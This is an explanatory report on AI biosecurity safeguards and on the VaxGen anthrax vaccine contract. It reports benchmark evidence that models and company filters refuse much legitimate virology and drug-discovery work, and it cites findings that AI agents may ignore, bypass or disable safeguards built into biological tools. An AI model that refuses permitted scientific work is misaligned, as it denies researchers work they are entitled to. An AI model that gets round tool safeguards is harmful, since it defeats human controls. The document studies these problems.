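| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 67.2% | 52.3% | 98–100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 45.5% | 73.5% | 98–100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.6% | not repeated | 98–100% |

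The most permissive model answered more than 94 per cent of the questions it should have refused, and the strictest answered less than 4 per cent. Models from the same company can differ almost as much. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, refused only 41.1 per cent. Nearly all the models were weak on the same high-risk topic, which the paper does not name, and most of the 52 answered every question on it.

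Over-refusal was mostly a problem with Claude. Most models answered more than 98 per cent of the harmless questions, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused almost a quarter of them. The questions it wrongly refused were mostly close to the boundary between harmless and harmful, so it would rarely refuse a question about a topic like photosynthesis. Anthropic's models also tended to refuse conceptual questions, while other companies' models mainly refused practical ones.

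Google appears to have switched on a filter outside the model between the two runs. Gemini's refusals of risky questions rose by 28 percentage points while its answers to harmless ones hardly changed, which suggests that a developer can refuse more without frustrating ordinary users. GPT-5.5 became 15 points more permissive over the same few weeks, so a regulator or customer who relied on the first run would have been wrong about both models by midsummer.

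BioTIER counts a model's refusal to answer a question in the second group as a success because the test assumes an ordinary user. The same refusal hinders a virologist who needs the answer. BioSecBench-Refusal comes closer to a scientist's experience because it tests AI agents on longer research tasks, most of which include data files. It has 61 routine tasks adapted from published studies and 46 fictional "red-team" tasks in which the hazard becomes clear only when the agent analyzes the data. Wintermute and colleagues ran each task three times on 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it use tools.

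The agents refused between 7 and 74 per cent of the legitimate, routine tasks, depending on the combination, and between 1 and 62 per cent of the red-team tasks, which concealed hazards. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the red-team tasks. Claude Opus models refused most often in both sets. The gap between the two refusal rates widened as the tasks required stricter laboratory containment, at least up to the third of the four biosafety levels.

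Most refusals came from the companies' filters, which blocked tasks before the model had examined them. GPT-5.5's filter stopped 40 per cent of the routine tasks, and the model declined another 4 per cent. Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the filters react more to the wording of a request than to the biology. For example, one routine task is a request for molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, which a scientist might need to develop an antivenom. The word "toxin" alone could trigger a filter.

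As evidence, the paper cites the close correlation between refusal rates in the two sets (0.91, where 1 is a perfect match), but that could also arise because some companies are stricter about everything. The higher refusal rate for legitimate work than for red-team tasks is more persuasive, because a filter that understood the biology should have produced the opposite pattern. However, the red-team tasks were written to avoid obvious warning words, so the comparison was bound to disadvantage filters that depend on them. The paper also cautions that the routine tasks are not perfectly safe, and that a developer might reasonably refuse some of them.

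Asking agents to judge whether a task is acceptable may help a little. When the researchers did this, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly rejected 14.5 to 19.6 per cent of the red-team tasks, compared with 13 per cent when asked only to do the work. The filters blocked so many requests that few cases remained for this comparison.

### The cost to vaccine and drug research

People who develop medical countermeasures have to ask about pathogens and toxins. Makers of live vaccines grow the organism they want to protect people from. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a medicine for high blood pressure, which scientists developed by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A classifier that blocks questions about virology, toxicology and drug design will therefore block questions from many of the scientists working on defences against an epidemic.

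When Fable 5 blocks a request from these scientists, the request still goes to a capable older model, but that model may be considerably less capable than the best one. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* presented results on protein design and chemical analysis, which are tasks in early drug development. Anthropic obtained them using both its Opus models and the more powerful Mythos models, and acknowledged in the same article that its most capable model was blocking life science research.

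Neither benchmark measures how much time researchers lose to refusals or whether refusals have delayed any vaccine or drug. Routine refusals matter more for agents than for chatbots because a refusal at any step can make a long task fail. A scientist can rephrase a question that a chatbot refuses, but an agent that stops halfway through an overnight analysis may leave nothing usable.

### Vetted access and its record so far

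Developers have responded by loosening restrictions for verified scientists. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted version of its services to selected institutions that already have a contract with the company. Before granting access, OpenAI reviews factors including the applicant's biosafety and security controls. It concedes that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

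Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. IntuitionLabs describes it as invitation-only. In August 2026, Anthropic said in *Expanding support for scientists* that it was working with the US government on access to Mythos-class models for life science professionals and had enrolled the first participants. It said other biologists and chemists would have to stay with Opus models for the time being.

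This short record shows that the companies can admit some scientists, but these announcements give no information on how many have applied, how long approval takes or what the participants have achieved. OpenAI requires an existing contract, which favours large institutions over small laboratories and new firms. The Frontier Model Forum adds that identity checks raise privacy concerns and may exclude legitimate users who want to remain anonymous, and that impostors can pass them with stolen identities.

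Verification also addresses only part of the problem that the five cases raised. Those users were apparently real scientists, some backed by credible institutions. Checking their credentials would have confirmed this, but the question was what their institutions wanted the research for. A company can settle that by admitting only institutions in countries it trusts, but this shuts out scientists elsewhere who are working on the same diseases. Anthropic nevertheless concludes that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities, because a classifier cannot reliably identify intent in highly technical work. It also wants to retain enough data to spot misuse, so scientists may have to give up some privacy in return for more freedom.

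### What outsiders cannot see

None of this evidence shows how many attacks were prevented. Someone who expects a refusal may never ask, which leaves no record. Someone who is refused may give up, try again under another name or go to a competitor, and the company that refused usually cannot tell which. The benchmarks record how models respond to testers' requests, so they cannot show how a person with harmful intent would react to a refusal.

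Undetected misuse is just as hard to estimate. Anthropic calls its five cases examples of the most notable activity it has found, and gives no total for biological investigations or mistaken bans. The classifiers stopped little or nothing in three of the five, so the company had to find those by other means, and it can't know how many similar projects it missed. A lack of published cases from another developer doesn't show that its models are safer, because that company may have looked less hard or kept its findings private. A person who downloads a model and runs it privately would not appear in any company's records.

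## Openly released models and the time before a capability spreads

Most of the safeguards at companies such as Anthropic run on the company's own computers, so they do not protect a copy of an open-weight model on someone else's machine. Only the refusal training comes with the published weights (the model's parameters), and users can remove it. Some open-weight models rarely refuse even before anyone modifies them. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, refused fewer than 6 per cent of the risky questions in the BioTIER test. A developer can later publish a safer version, but everyone who downloaded the old one still has it.

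The lack of outside control is also why some scientists want these models. A virologist can switch to an open-weight model when a hosted one refuses to answer questions, and a hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patients' data to another company. A ban on releasing capable models would therefore hurt many of the people already harmed by over-refusal.

### How long the delay lasts

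Open-weight models have usually trailed the best hosted ones, so a dangerous capability should appear first in a hosted model, which a company can still control. Estimates of the delay are imprecise. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (April 2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, wrote that open equivalents of frontier models arrived after "a lag of months or years".

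That range is too wide to plan around. OpenAI's o3 outscored virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test in April 2025. A downloadable model would match o3 by October 2025 with a six-month lag, but not until April 2027 with a two-year lag.

Even a precise estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind hosted ones in general ability would be an uncertain guide to the lag in biology. The biological lag could be longer if a developer left biological data out of a model's training, or shorter if other people trained the model further on biology after its release. Giving each new open-weight model the same biology tests as hosted models would measure this lag directly. Testers would have to remove the refusal training first, because the scores don't distinguish refusals from a lack of knowledge.

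The cost of hardware also delays the spread of a capability, since a model that anyone may download can still be too large for an ordinary computer. Toner observes that a laptop with a high-end gaming chip can often do a task only a couple of years after the task required a world-class computing cluster. This delay matters less to an attacker with some money, who can rent larger machines.

### Biological design tools

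Biologists also use specialised AI models trained on DNA, proteins and experimental measurements instead of ordinary text. These *biological design tools* predict what a biological molecule will look like or do, or propose new ones. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein. Evo 2 was trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA and can generate new sequences the length of a small genome. According to a September 2026 review by Chan and colleagues, researchers have used Evo 2 and its predecessor to design complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. As of that review, no published study had shown an AI system designing a new human pathogen that worked in experiments.

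A chatbot's refusals don't cover these tools because people can use them without a chatbot. Many take in a sequence or a structure and return another, so a filter has no written request that could reveal a harmful purpose. The calculation is often the same whatever the purpose. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used protein models to predict which variants of the virus would escape immunity, and such predictions help vaccine developers choose their targets.

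Many of the tools are free. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 of them in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the four years before. Of the 57 leading tools the surveyors examined in detail, 82.5 per cent had at least one open-source component. Of the tools they classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5 per cent were fully open source, though this group was small enough that judging a few tools differently would change the percentage noticeably. The survey also found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easy it was to obtain, which suggests that developers were not restricting the riskier tools more than the others.

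Scientists' custom of sharing their tools makes access hard to restrict. DeepMind first offered AlphaFold 3 only through a website, where users could submit questions but could not run or alter the model. After researchers objected, the company released the code and gave the parameters to academics who applied for them. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report on biosecurity, cite this as a case where pressure from researchers weakened some protections. They favour tiered access, with stricter checks on users of riskier tools. Keeping a tool on its host's servers also lets the host watch for suspicious patterns of use. But many developers of these tools are academic groups that can't afford to run such a service, so the report proposes that the federal government host the tools.

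Until recently the tools were also hard to use. A biologist had to choose the right one, prepare the data, write code and interpret technical output. AI agents, models that can operate other software, can increasingly do this work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) reports that agents can already manage the early steps of choosing and running several such tools. It cites RAND experiments suggesting that safeguards inside the tools will not be enough, because an agent may ignore, bypass or disable them.

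Safeguards on hosted models therefore have some indirect influence over the use of design tools. If a novice needs a hosted agent to operate a tool, the company that runs the agent can block the work, but it can't stop an expert who needs no help or a novice whose agent is an open-weight model.

### Leaving dangerous data out of training

Users can strip refusals from a downloaded model, so some developers have tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model itself by leaving certain data out of training. In the best-documented attempt, Evo 2's developers excluded the genomes of viruses known to infect humans.

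The exclusion only partly worked, because the weights were public and other researchers could train the model further on the kind of data its developers had withheld. Chan and colleagues say the altered model gained a modest ability to recognise variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, who identify the model as the earlier Evo 1, call the improvement significant. Either way, the exclusion made misuse harder without preventing it. Someone had to find the data, prepare it and retrain the model, which takes more skill than typing a question, though the Frontier Model Forum warns that AI agents may help with that work too.

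The experiment tested a DNA model, so it is weaker evidence about chatbots. A chatbot learns biology from a vast amount of text that mixes hazardous passages with textbooks and vaccine papers. A developer who removed too much of this text would make the model less useful for medicine, and a user could still give it the missing documents.

Exclusion is less effective because the withheld data are easy to find. The main sequence databases are open to everyone, and nobody can recall the copies. In *Science* in February 2026, a group of university researchers therefore proposed restricting only a small part of the data that laboratories have yet to produce, chiefly measurements that would help a model predict or design traits such as transmissibility. Their scheme has five levels. Data at the lowest level would stay open to everyone, while scientists could analyse the most sensitive data only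 inside a secure computer system, without downloading it.

### Permanent denial or a temporary delay

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to keep the most dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists permanently, a policy they call *nonproliferation*, borrowing the term from nuclear weapons. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Toner wrote her article in reply to their policy.

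*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that biology favours the attacker. A pathogen copies itself, while a vaccine or drug takes a long time to develop and then has to reach people who may already be ill. Many viruses still have no cure. The paper reasons that if defenders cannot catch up, society should prevent the means of attack from spreading.

They propose three kinds of control. Governments would license sales of advanced AI chips and track the chips, much as they track enriched uranium. Companies would protect their models' weights from theft by terrorists and leaks by staff. Hosted models would have the kinds of safeguards and vetted access that developers already use. For open-weight models, they propose an international agreement not to release any model with the abilities of an expert virologist, since published weights would be "irreversibly proliferated".

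Toner accepts most of their premises. She agrees that AI could make mass-casualty attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them and that society cannot yet reliably stop them. She objects because matching any given level of AI performance becomes cheaper every year, even as training the best model in the world becomes more expensive. A government can track who is building the most advanced AI by watching a few enormous computing centres. But helping with a biological weapon requires a fixed level of capability, and the number of people who can afford that level keeps growing.

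Suppose that a model able to give such help costs $100 million to train, and that the cost falls by two-thirds each year. After three years it would cost about $3.7 million, and after five about $400,000. A government would have to watch a handful of companies at first, and thousands of firms, universities and wealthy individuals five years later. An agreement among today's leading developers to keep their weights secret would not prevent this, because others could train an equivalent model.

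Toner illustrates this with an imaginary nuclear history in which a bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could guard enrichment plants at first, but eventually the traces of uranium in ordinary soil would be enough for a bomb, and anyone with a large plot of land would be a suspect. Controls on AI would likewise have to become more and more intrusive, and would still fail.

She criticises supporters of open release who end the argument there, and argues that governments should use the delay to prepare. She treats it as an *adaptation buffer*, the time between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability. During the buffer, governments know what attackers will soon be able to do. For biology she suggests screening DNA orders, developing vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens, building the means to produce them quickly, stockpiling protective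 equipment and improving disease detection. She says she is no biosecurity expert and offers the list only as a sketch.

According to Toner, developers can lengthen the buffer by holding back open release for a limited time, and better forecasts can lengthen it by letting people start preparing sooner.

The most serious objection to this plan is that biology favours the attacker, since a buffer is of little use if the defences cannot be ready before it ends. The objection is strongest for vaccines and drugs that scientists can start developing only after identifying the pathogen, and much weaker for respirators and DNA screening, which can be in place beforehand.

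A single company or government that refused to join the proposed agreement on open-weight models could defeat it with one release. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that no major power wants terrorists to have such tools, and that the United States, the Soviet Union and China cooperated on weapons control out of self-interest. But those agreements covered materials that remained scarce, and Toner argues that the capability to help with a weapon will not stay scarce.

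In the short term, the two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Toner supports keeping frontier models private for a time and accepts that all three kinds of control could be part of a wider strategy. She also thinks chip controls may help governments keep track of the most advanced AI projects, though they cannot stop someone from running a few chips in a basement. In her experience, many people who call for nonproliferation say, when pressed, that they want open releases delayed by a year or two. Hendrycks and colleagues do not claim that their controls would be airtight. They disagree with Toner about whether denial can last, and therefore about whether it can replace other defences.

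Toner also warns that her strategy may fail. Several new threats could arrive at once, or the defences could prove too hard to build in the time available. Someone could also discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much more capable, leaving almost no buffer. She still thinks it is better to make the most of whatever time there is than to rely on restricting access.

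The ability to help novices create known pathogens may have spread by now. Toner wrote in April 2025 that the buffer period before it spread had already begun, partly because OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of giving such help. That was twenty months ago, so if openly released models lag the leading ones by a matter of months, anyone can now download a model with this ability.

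### Screening DNA orders

To use a biological design made on a computer, a person must in many cases first turn it into physical DNA, usually by ordering the DNA from a specialist company. The company can check the order without knowing which AI model, if any, the customer used, so screening applies equally to users of hosted chatbots, open-weight models and design tools.

When an order matches an entry in a supplier's database of dangerous sequences, the supplier looks more closely at the order and at whether the customer has a legitimate reason for it. A vaccine laboratory may well have one, so a match does not automatically mean a refusal. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace this screening to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Companies began to screen voluntarily over the following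 years.

The US government first made screening of synthetic DNA orders a condition of its research grants in 2024. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace those rules, and they published the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, sets out the new requirements in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026). Anyone who receives federal money for life science research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from approved suppliers. To be approved, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

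The earlier rules relied mainly on suppliers' word that they complied. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, will now set the standards and test the screening systems. A grant recipient who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

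The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. Under the new rules, an approved machine may run a job only if a verified screening system has authorised it, with limited exceptions for offline work.

These are conditions on federal money, so they do not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. They take full effect only in October 2027, and a later administration could revise them without Congress. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, would widen the requirement, but neither had become law when NTI wrote in mid-November. A separate federal programme makes it a crime to possess listed pathogens without authorisation, but according to Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, it is not a crime to develop a new pathogen that is not on the list.

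A supplier with both federally funded and private customers may find it simplest to screen everyone. One that serves only private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and can undercut competitors that do. This helps explain why DNA manufacturers have asked for regulation. In June 2026 some of their leaders signed an open letter in favour of mandatory screening, along with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). The AI companies gave up little by signing, since the duties would fall on another industry.

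Other countries' rules matter too, because customers can order from abroad. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. Hopkins thinks foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep their American customers, which could spread screening faster than a treaty would. Monrad and colleagues (2026), writing for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, hope that more than 80 per cent of suppliers will screen both orders and customers by 2030, which could still leave nearly a fifth that don't do both.

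Most screening systems look for similarity to known threats, so they are weakest against sequences that resemble nothing in the database, and Chan and colleagues warn that AI design tools can produce functional sequences of that kind. Newer systems try to predict what a sequence would do. The Frontier Model Forum reports that upgraded software has caught some sequences that AI had reworked, but adds that screening will have to keep adapting. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes a prototype watermark built by Google DeepMind, a hidden signature in AI-designed proteins that a DNA supplier could detect. A watermark identifies only the output of tools that apply it, and someone who runs an open-source tool privately could choose one that does not.

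In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news report, Wang (2026) describes how scientists reacted to the November policy. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomes the policy as a start but finds some of its key terms vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the rules apply to new benchtop machines but not to the many already in laboratories. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back or exchange these existing machines. Gronvall adds that scientists can alter organisms without ordering synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will have the money to do so much work so quickly.

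DNA screening was the first biological defence on Toner's list, and it is among the easier ones to build because the software exists and the leading suppliers already use it. But the American rules will take full effect two and a half years after she wrote that the buffer had begun, and they still won't cover private buyers. Gronvall considers screening necessary but only one measure among many, and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness.

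## The VaxGen anthrax vaccine contract and what replaced it

More money for vaccines does not guarantee that a vaccine will be delivered. Project BioShield's first contract, and the largest of its early years, was for a new anthrax vaccine from VaxGen, a small California company. The contract ended after two years, and VaxGen delivered no doses. By then Congress had decided to change how the government pays for countermeasures.

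### The case for a new vaccine

After an anthrax attack, exposed people would first take antibiotics. A vaccine given with the antibiotics can protect for longer and may let people stop taking them sooner. In 2001 the United States had one licensed anthrax vaccine, now called BioThrax, which it used mainly for soldiers. BioThrax required six doses over 18 months and a booster every year, and hundreds of service members refused it. According to GAO's report on the VaxGen contract, the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, judged the vaccine safe and effective in 2002 but "far from optimal".

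Military researchers had found a promising alternative in the late 1980s. It used a single purified anthrax protein, made by genetic engineering and called recombinant protective antigen (rPA), to provoke an immune response. Officials hoped it would require only three doses and cause fewer side effects.

In September 2002, a year after the anthrax letters, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) hired VaxGen and the British firm Avecia to develop rPA vaccines. It chose two companies because vaccine candidates often fail, and it reimbursed their costs because nobody could predict them. Both companies received a second contract in autumn 2003. VaxGen's required it to run a phase 2 trial, which tests doses and safety in a larger group of volunteers, and to find out how long the vaccine would keep in storage. This work was due to continue until October 2006.

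On 4 November 2004, before the results were in, HHS awarded VaxGen a BioShield contract worth $877.5 million for 75 million doses, enough for 25 million people. Officials had judged that number sufficient for simultaneous attacks on New York, Los Angeles and Washington, according to a *Los Angeles Times* investigation summarised in CIDRAP News' *Newspaper says lobbying helped sink anthrax vaccine* (2007). The first 25 million doses were due within two years, and HHS would pay VaxGen only on delivery. At the time, the company was at least a year from finishing its phase 2 trials and had not completed the storage tests its first research contract required.

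VaxGen later told BioWorld (2006) that HHS had added the timetable "at the 11th hour". The company said it had objected strenuously, but that a firm its size had little choice but to take the offer or leave it.

### Two years of delays

In the spring of 2005 VaxGen discovered that an aluminium additive, meant to strengthen the vaccine, was weakening it, and the company had to change the formula. In May 2006 HHS delayed the start of deliveries by two years and, according to VaxGen, demanded more studies.

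On 3 November 2006 the FDA stopped VaxGen from starting its next phase 2 trial. The company's data did not show that the vaccine would stay stable long enough, and a loss of potency during the trial would have made the results hard to interpret. VaxGen's scientists did not consider the loss significant. The company's shares fell 56 per cent on the news, according to the Los Angeles Times' *VaxGen’s anthrax vaccine hits snag*.

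HHS gave VaxGen until 18 December to start the trial. The company presented more data to the FDA on 13 December, but the agency still found too little evidence that the vaccine was stable to lift its hold. HHS cancelled the contract on 19 December, according to CIDRAP News' *HHS cancels VaxGen anthrax vaccine contract* (2006). VaxGen stopped developing the vaccine in May 2007 and looked for another company to license it, according to CIDRAP News' *VaxGen stops work on anthrax vaccine, seeks partner* (2007).

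HHS had paid VaxGen only about $1.5 million under the contract, for security upgrades, but NIAID had separately put about $100 million into the company's vaccine. The remaining $877 million or so of the contract money went back to BioShield for other purchases, according to the Congressional Research Service. VaxGen had spent more than $175 million. The government's greater loss was time. HHS had wanted an improved vaccine by November 2006, but the FDA did not approve one until July 2023, and it came from a different company.

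### Why the contract failed

GAO put much of the blame on the decision to buy so early. HHS had no objective method of judging how mature the vaccine was, and its officials felt an urgent need to show the public that a better one was coming. They told GAO they had been 80 to 90 per cent confident of success, while a senior VaxGen official put the chances at 10 to 15 per cent. Industry experts told GAO that a vaccine at this stage is usually five to eight years from completion and has about a 30 per cent chance of success. HHS later gave the vaccine the same score for technical maturity in December 2006 as at the time of the award.

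The early purchase also disrupted the research it depended on. NIAID cancelled several later milestones in VaxGen's development contract to free up money for earlier ones that the company was struggling to meet. HHS denied that the BioShield award had displaced development funding, but GAO replied that this funding had largely stopped once HHS made the award. NIAID officials said the BioShield purchase had come too early.

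HHS defended its decision in a letter printed with GAO's report, saying that four manufacturers had bid and that companies consulted in 2003 had indicated the timetable was achievable. The department's inspector general had found the award consistent with the BioShield law, which allows the government to buy products still in development. GAO objected to the demand for 25 million doses in two years, which it considered unrealistic even for a larger company, but it did not dispute that the award was legal.

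VaxGen knew the odds when it accepted those terms. If its own estimate was right, the contract's expected revenue was about $88 million to $132 million, less than the company eventually spent. Its only other product was a smallpox vaccine for which it had no contract. Company officials told GAO they were counting on HHS to be flexible about the deadline. No large drug company had bid, which the Federation of American Scientists attributes to the size of the risk.

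VaxGen never had more than 120 employees and lacked specialists in vaccine formulation and stability. Many key staff left, including the chief scientific officer, who had been central to reformulating the vaccine. A large company could have assigned an entire department to the problem. NIAID convened a panel of outside experts. NIAID says it also offered to pay for specialists to work with VaxGen and the company declined, while VaxGen says NIAID refused to fund the work the panel recommended.

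The company also signed before anyone knew what evidence the FDA would require. The contract called for doctors to give the vaccine in an emergency under a "contingency use" protocol, a term the FDA does not use. The protocol would have followed the existing rules for experimental products, under which every recipient must give written consent and officials must report as much as they would in a clinical trial. Meeting those rules for millions of people after an attack would be very hard. The BioShield law created emergency use authorization, which relaxed both requirements, but in return the FDA could expect stronger evidence that the product was safe and effective.

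The FDA published its first draft guidance on emergency use authorizations in June 2005, seven months after the award. NIAID had assumed that a BioShield product needed to be about 30 per cent of the way to a licence, but now judged that it needed to be 85 to 90 per cent of the way. HHS argued that manufacturers are responsible for finding out what the FDA requires, and that VaxGen had not asked about emergency use until December 2005. The FDA answered the following month.

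Unclear requirements made the project slower and more expensive, but they do not explain why the vaccine lost potency. VaxGen would have had to solve that problem under any requirements, so the early award and the company's limited resources are more convincing explanations.

### The role of a competitor

BioThrax's manufacturer, BioPort, later renamed Emergent BioSolutions, saw the VaxGen contract as a threat to its survival. According to the *Los Angeles Times* investigation, the company paid 52 lobbyists a total of $5.29 million between 2004 and June 2007. They argued that civilians had no stockpiled vaccine, that BioThrax was available immediately while VaxGen's product was unproven, and that Emergent might stop production if the government did not buy doses for civilians. The newspaper concluded that the campaign damaged VaxGen's credibility and made officials less willing to give it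 time.

Philip Russell, a vaccine scientist who had supported the VaxGen project as a senior government official, told the newspaper that politics had driven the cancellation. He thought VaxGen would probably have solved the problem with a little more time. HHS said it had cancelled the contract because of "poor performance". John Clerici, a lawyer who advised vaccine makers, told BioWorld that VaxGen alone was at fault because it had not delivered what it promised.

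The lobbying may well have reduced officials' patience, but the FDA based its decision to halt the trial on the company's data. BioWorld reported that in April 2025 South Korea approved the world's first rPA vaccine, developed by GC Biopharma and the country's disease control agency. This supports Russell's view that the scientific problem was solvable, but not his view that VaxGen was close to solving it.

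### What the contract left to the company

BioShield had promised VaxGen a buyer but left the company with the risk that the vaccine would not work. Clerici thought the outcome showed that this arrangement had merit, since taxpayers had not paid for a vaccine they never received.

That is true of the money, but the government needed a vaccine more than a refund. It had placed its whole order for the new vaccine with VaxGen. When the aluminium additive failed, VaxGen had to pay for a new formula itself or raise money from investors, who were unlikely to put more into a product already in trouble. Because the price was fixed, VaxGen could not recover the extra cost later.

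The law did allow an advance of up to 10 per cent of the contract, almost $88 million, or about half of what VaxGen spent, and VaxGen asked for one. Noreen Hynes, who headed the HHS office responsible for BioShield purchases, told the *Los Angeles Times* that she had sought permission to pay it but officials "at the highest level" refused.

### How BARDA was meant to fix this

President Bush signed the law creating BARDA on 19 December 2006, the day HHS cancelled the contract. Congress had passed it ten days earlier, after concluding that a promise to buy finished products was not enough. The law allowed milestone payments and let BARDA pay for late-stage development before the government committed to buying a product.

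Under current rules, a contract the size of VaxGen's could pay about $44 million for each milestone and up to $439 million before delivery. Such payments might have kept the company's scientists employed, but they would not necessarily have made the vaccine stable, and VaxGen would have earned nothing for a milestone it missed. BARDA's development funds address instability more directly because they can pay for storage tests and reformulation years before a purchase.

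BARDA can also support several candidates at once. Michael McCaul, the senior Republican on the subcommittee that examined BioShield in April 2007, made this point in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Can BioShield Effectively Procure Medical Countermeasures That Safeguard the Nation?* (2009). If each of three candidates has a 30 per cent chance of success and their failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one succeeds is 66 per cent. That chance is lower if all three rely on the same technology and could fail for the same reason.

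Critics cited by the Congressional Research Service objected that the government would inevitably pay for products that never worked, and that officials would make decisions better left to industry. The first objection is correct, but someone has to pay for the failures. Under the original law, companies were supposed to, and most large ones stayed away.

BARDA later applied the new approach to the same kind of vaccine. Biesecker reports in *Emergent BioSolutions Wins Potential $187 Million For New Anthrax Vaccine* that BARDA gave Emergent a contract worth up to $186.6 million to resume work on an rPA vaccine. The first $51 million covered two years of work, including formulation and stability studies, which VaxGen had been expected to finance largely itself. BARDA agreed to reimburse Emergent's costs and add a fixed fee. The United States still did not get an rPA vaccine before South Korea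 did.

### Dependence on Emergent

HHS started buying the older vaccine well before it gave up on VaxGen. In May 2005 it ordered 5 million doses of BioThrax for $122.7 million, which officials described as a stopgap. Representative Mike Rogers of Michigan, where the vaccine is made, pressed HHS to buy more, though his spokeswoman told Government Executive that he did not believe any of these vaccines should have a single source (*Biodefense Showdown*, 2006). HHS ordered another 5 million doses in May 2006, and by the end of that year the Michigan manufacturer was the only supplier.

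These purchases gave the country some protection while it waited. But even at three doses each, 10 million doses would cover only 3.3 million people, compared with the 25 million VaxGen's vaccine was meant to cover. In September 2007 HHS ordered 18.75 million more doses in a deal worth up to $448 million, according to CIDRAP News' *GAO critiques anthrax vaccine procurement, management* (2007).

By May 2011 BioShield had committed $691 million to BioThrax, 27 per cent of the roughly $2.56 billion it had committed to all products. The government spent more than that on the vaccine, because in 2008 HHS used $405 million from the stockpile's own budget to order another 14.5 million doses.

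BioShield also bought two *antitoxins*, which neutralise the poison that anthrax bacteria release. Antibiotics kill the bacteria, but patients with advanced disease may need an antitoxin too. HHS bought 65,000 doses of raxibacumab, an antibody drug from Human Genome Sciences, for $334 million. It also bought 10,000 doses of an immune globulin, a mixture of antibodies from human blood plasma, from Cangene for $144 million. That is about $5,000 and $14,000 a dose, compared with $24 for the vaccine. HHS signed the first contracts for both in mid-2006, before milestone payments existed, and both products reached the stockpile, so a purchase begun under the original BioShield terms could succeed.

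Together, the vaccine and the two antitoxins accounted for 46 per cent of BioShield's commitments up to May 2011. They were the only anthrax products BioShield had bought by then, and Emergent BioSolutions now sells all three.

Scientific American's *Anthrax vaccine* criticised the company's contracts as "seemingly exorbitant" and argued that lobbying had helped it keep its monopoly. The large vaccine orders also left less money for other threats. When HHS moved BioThrax purchases to the stockpile's annual budget in 2008, the vaccine began to compete for money with everything else in that budget. The Congressional Research Service noted that the CDC, which then ran the stockpile, did not generally receive extra money to replace products that BioShield had bought.

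Emergent replied that its lobbying had "ultimately served the national interest", because without it the government might have had no anthrax vaccine for civilians. Since VaxGen never delivered, this is a reasonable defence of the first orders, but a weaker one of the later orders, whose justification depended on how many doses the country needed and what else the money could have bought.

Relying on one manufacturer also means a fault at its factory could interrupt the whole supply. Manufacturing problems at Emergent led to the destruction of millions of COVID-19 vaccine doses, according to the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Preliminary Findings from Investigation into Emergent BioSolutions, Inc* (2021).

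### Doses that expire

BioThrax had a shelf life of three years, so the government had to keep buying it to maintain the same stock. It bought almost 29 million doses to hold at least 10 million from 2006 to 2011. At $24 a dose, replacing a third of a 10-million-dose stockpile each year costs about $80 million annually.

By 2007, three batches of vaccine in the civilian stockpile, worth more than $12 million, had already expired. GAO calculated that doses worth $123 million would expire in 2008 and another $106 million worth in 2009. It suggested that the Defense Department, which was buying the same vaccine for troops, could use the oldest doses from the stockpile while HHS replaced them with fresh ones.

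HHS estimated that this would save at most $25 million a year. It also reasonably objected that an expired dose is not necessarily wasted, since it offers protection while it is in the stockpile. GAO accepted that point and limited its criticism to doses that the military could have used. But its figure of more than $100 million a year was too high for savings from sharing alone. The military bought only about $55 million worth of BioThrax in the 2006 contract year, and GAO acknowledged that saving close to $100 million would also require HHS to reconsider how large a stockpile it needed.

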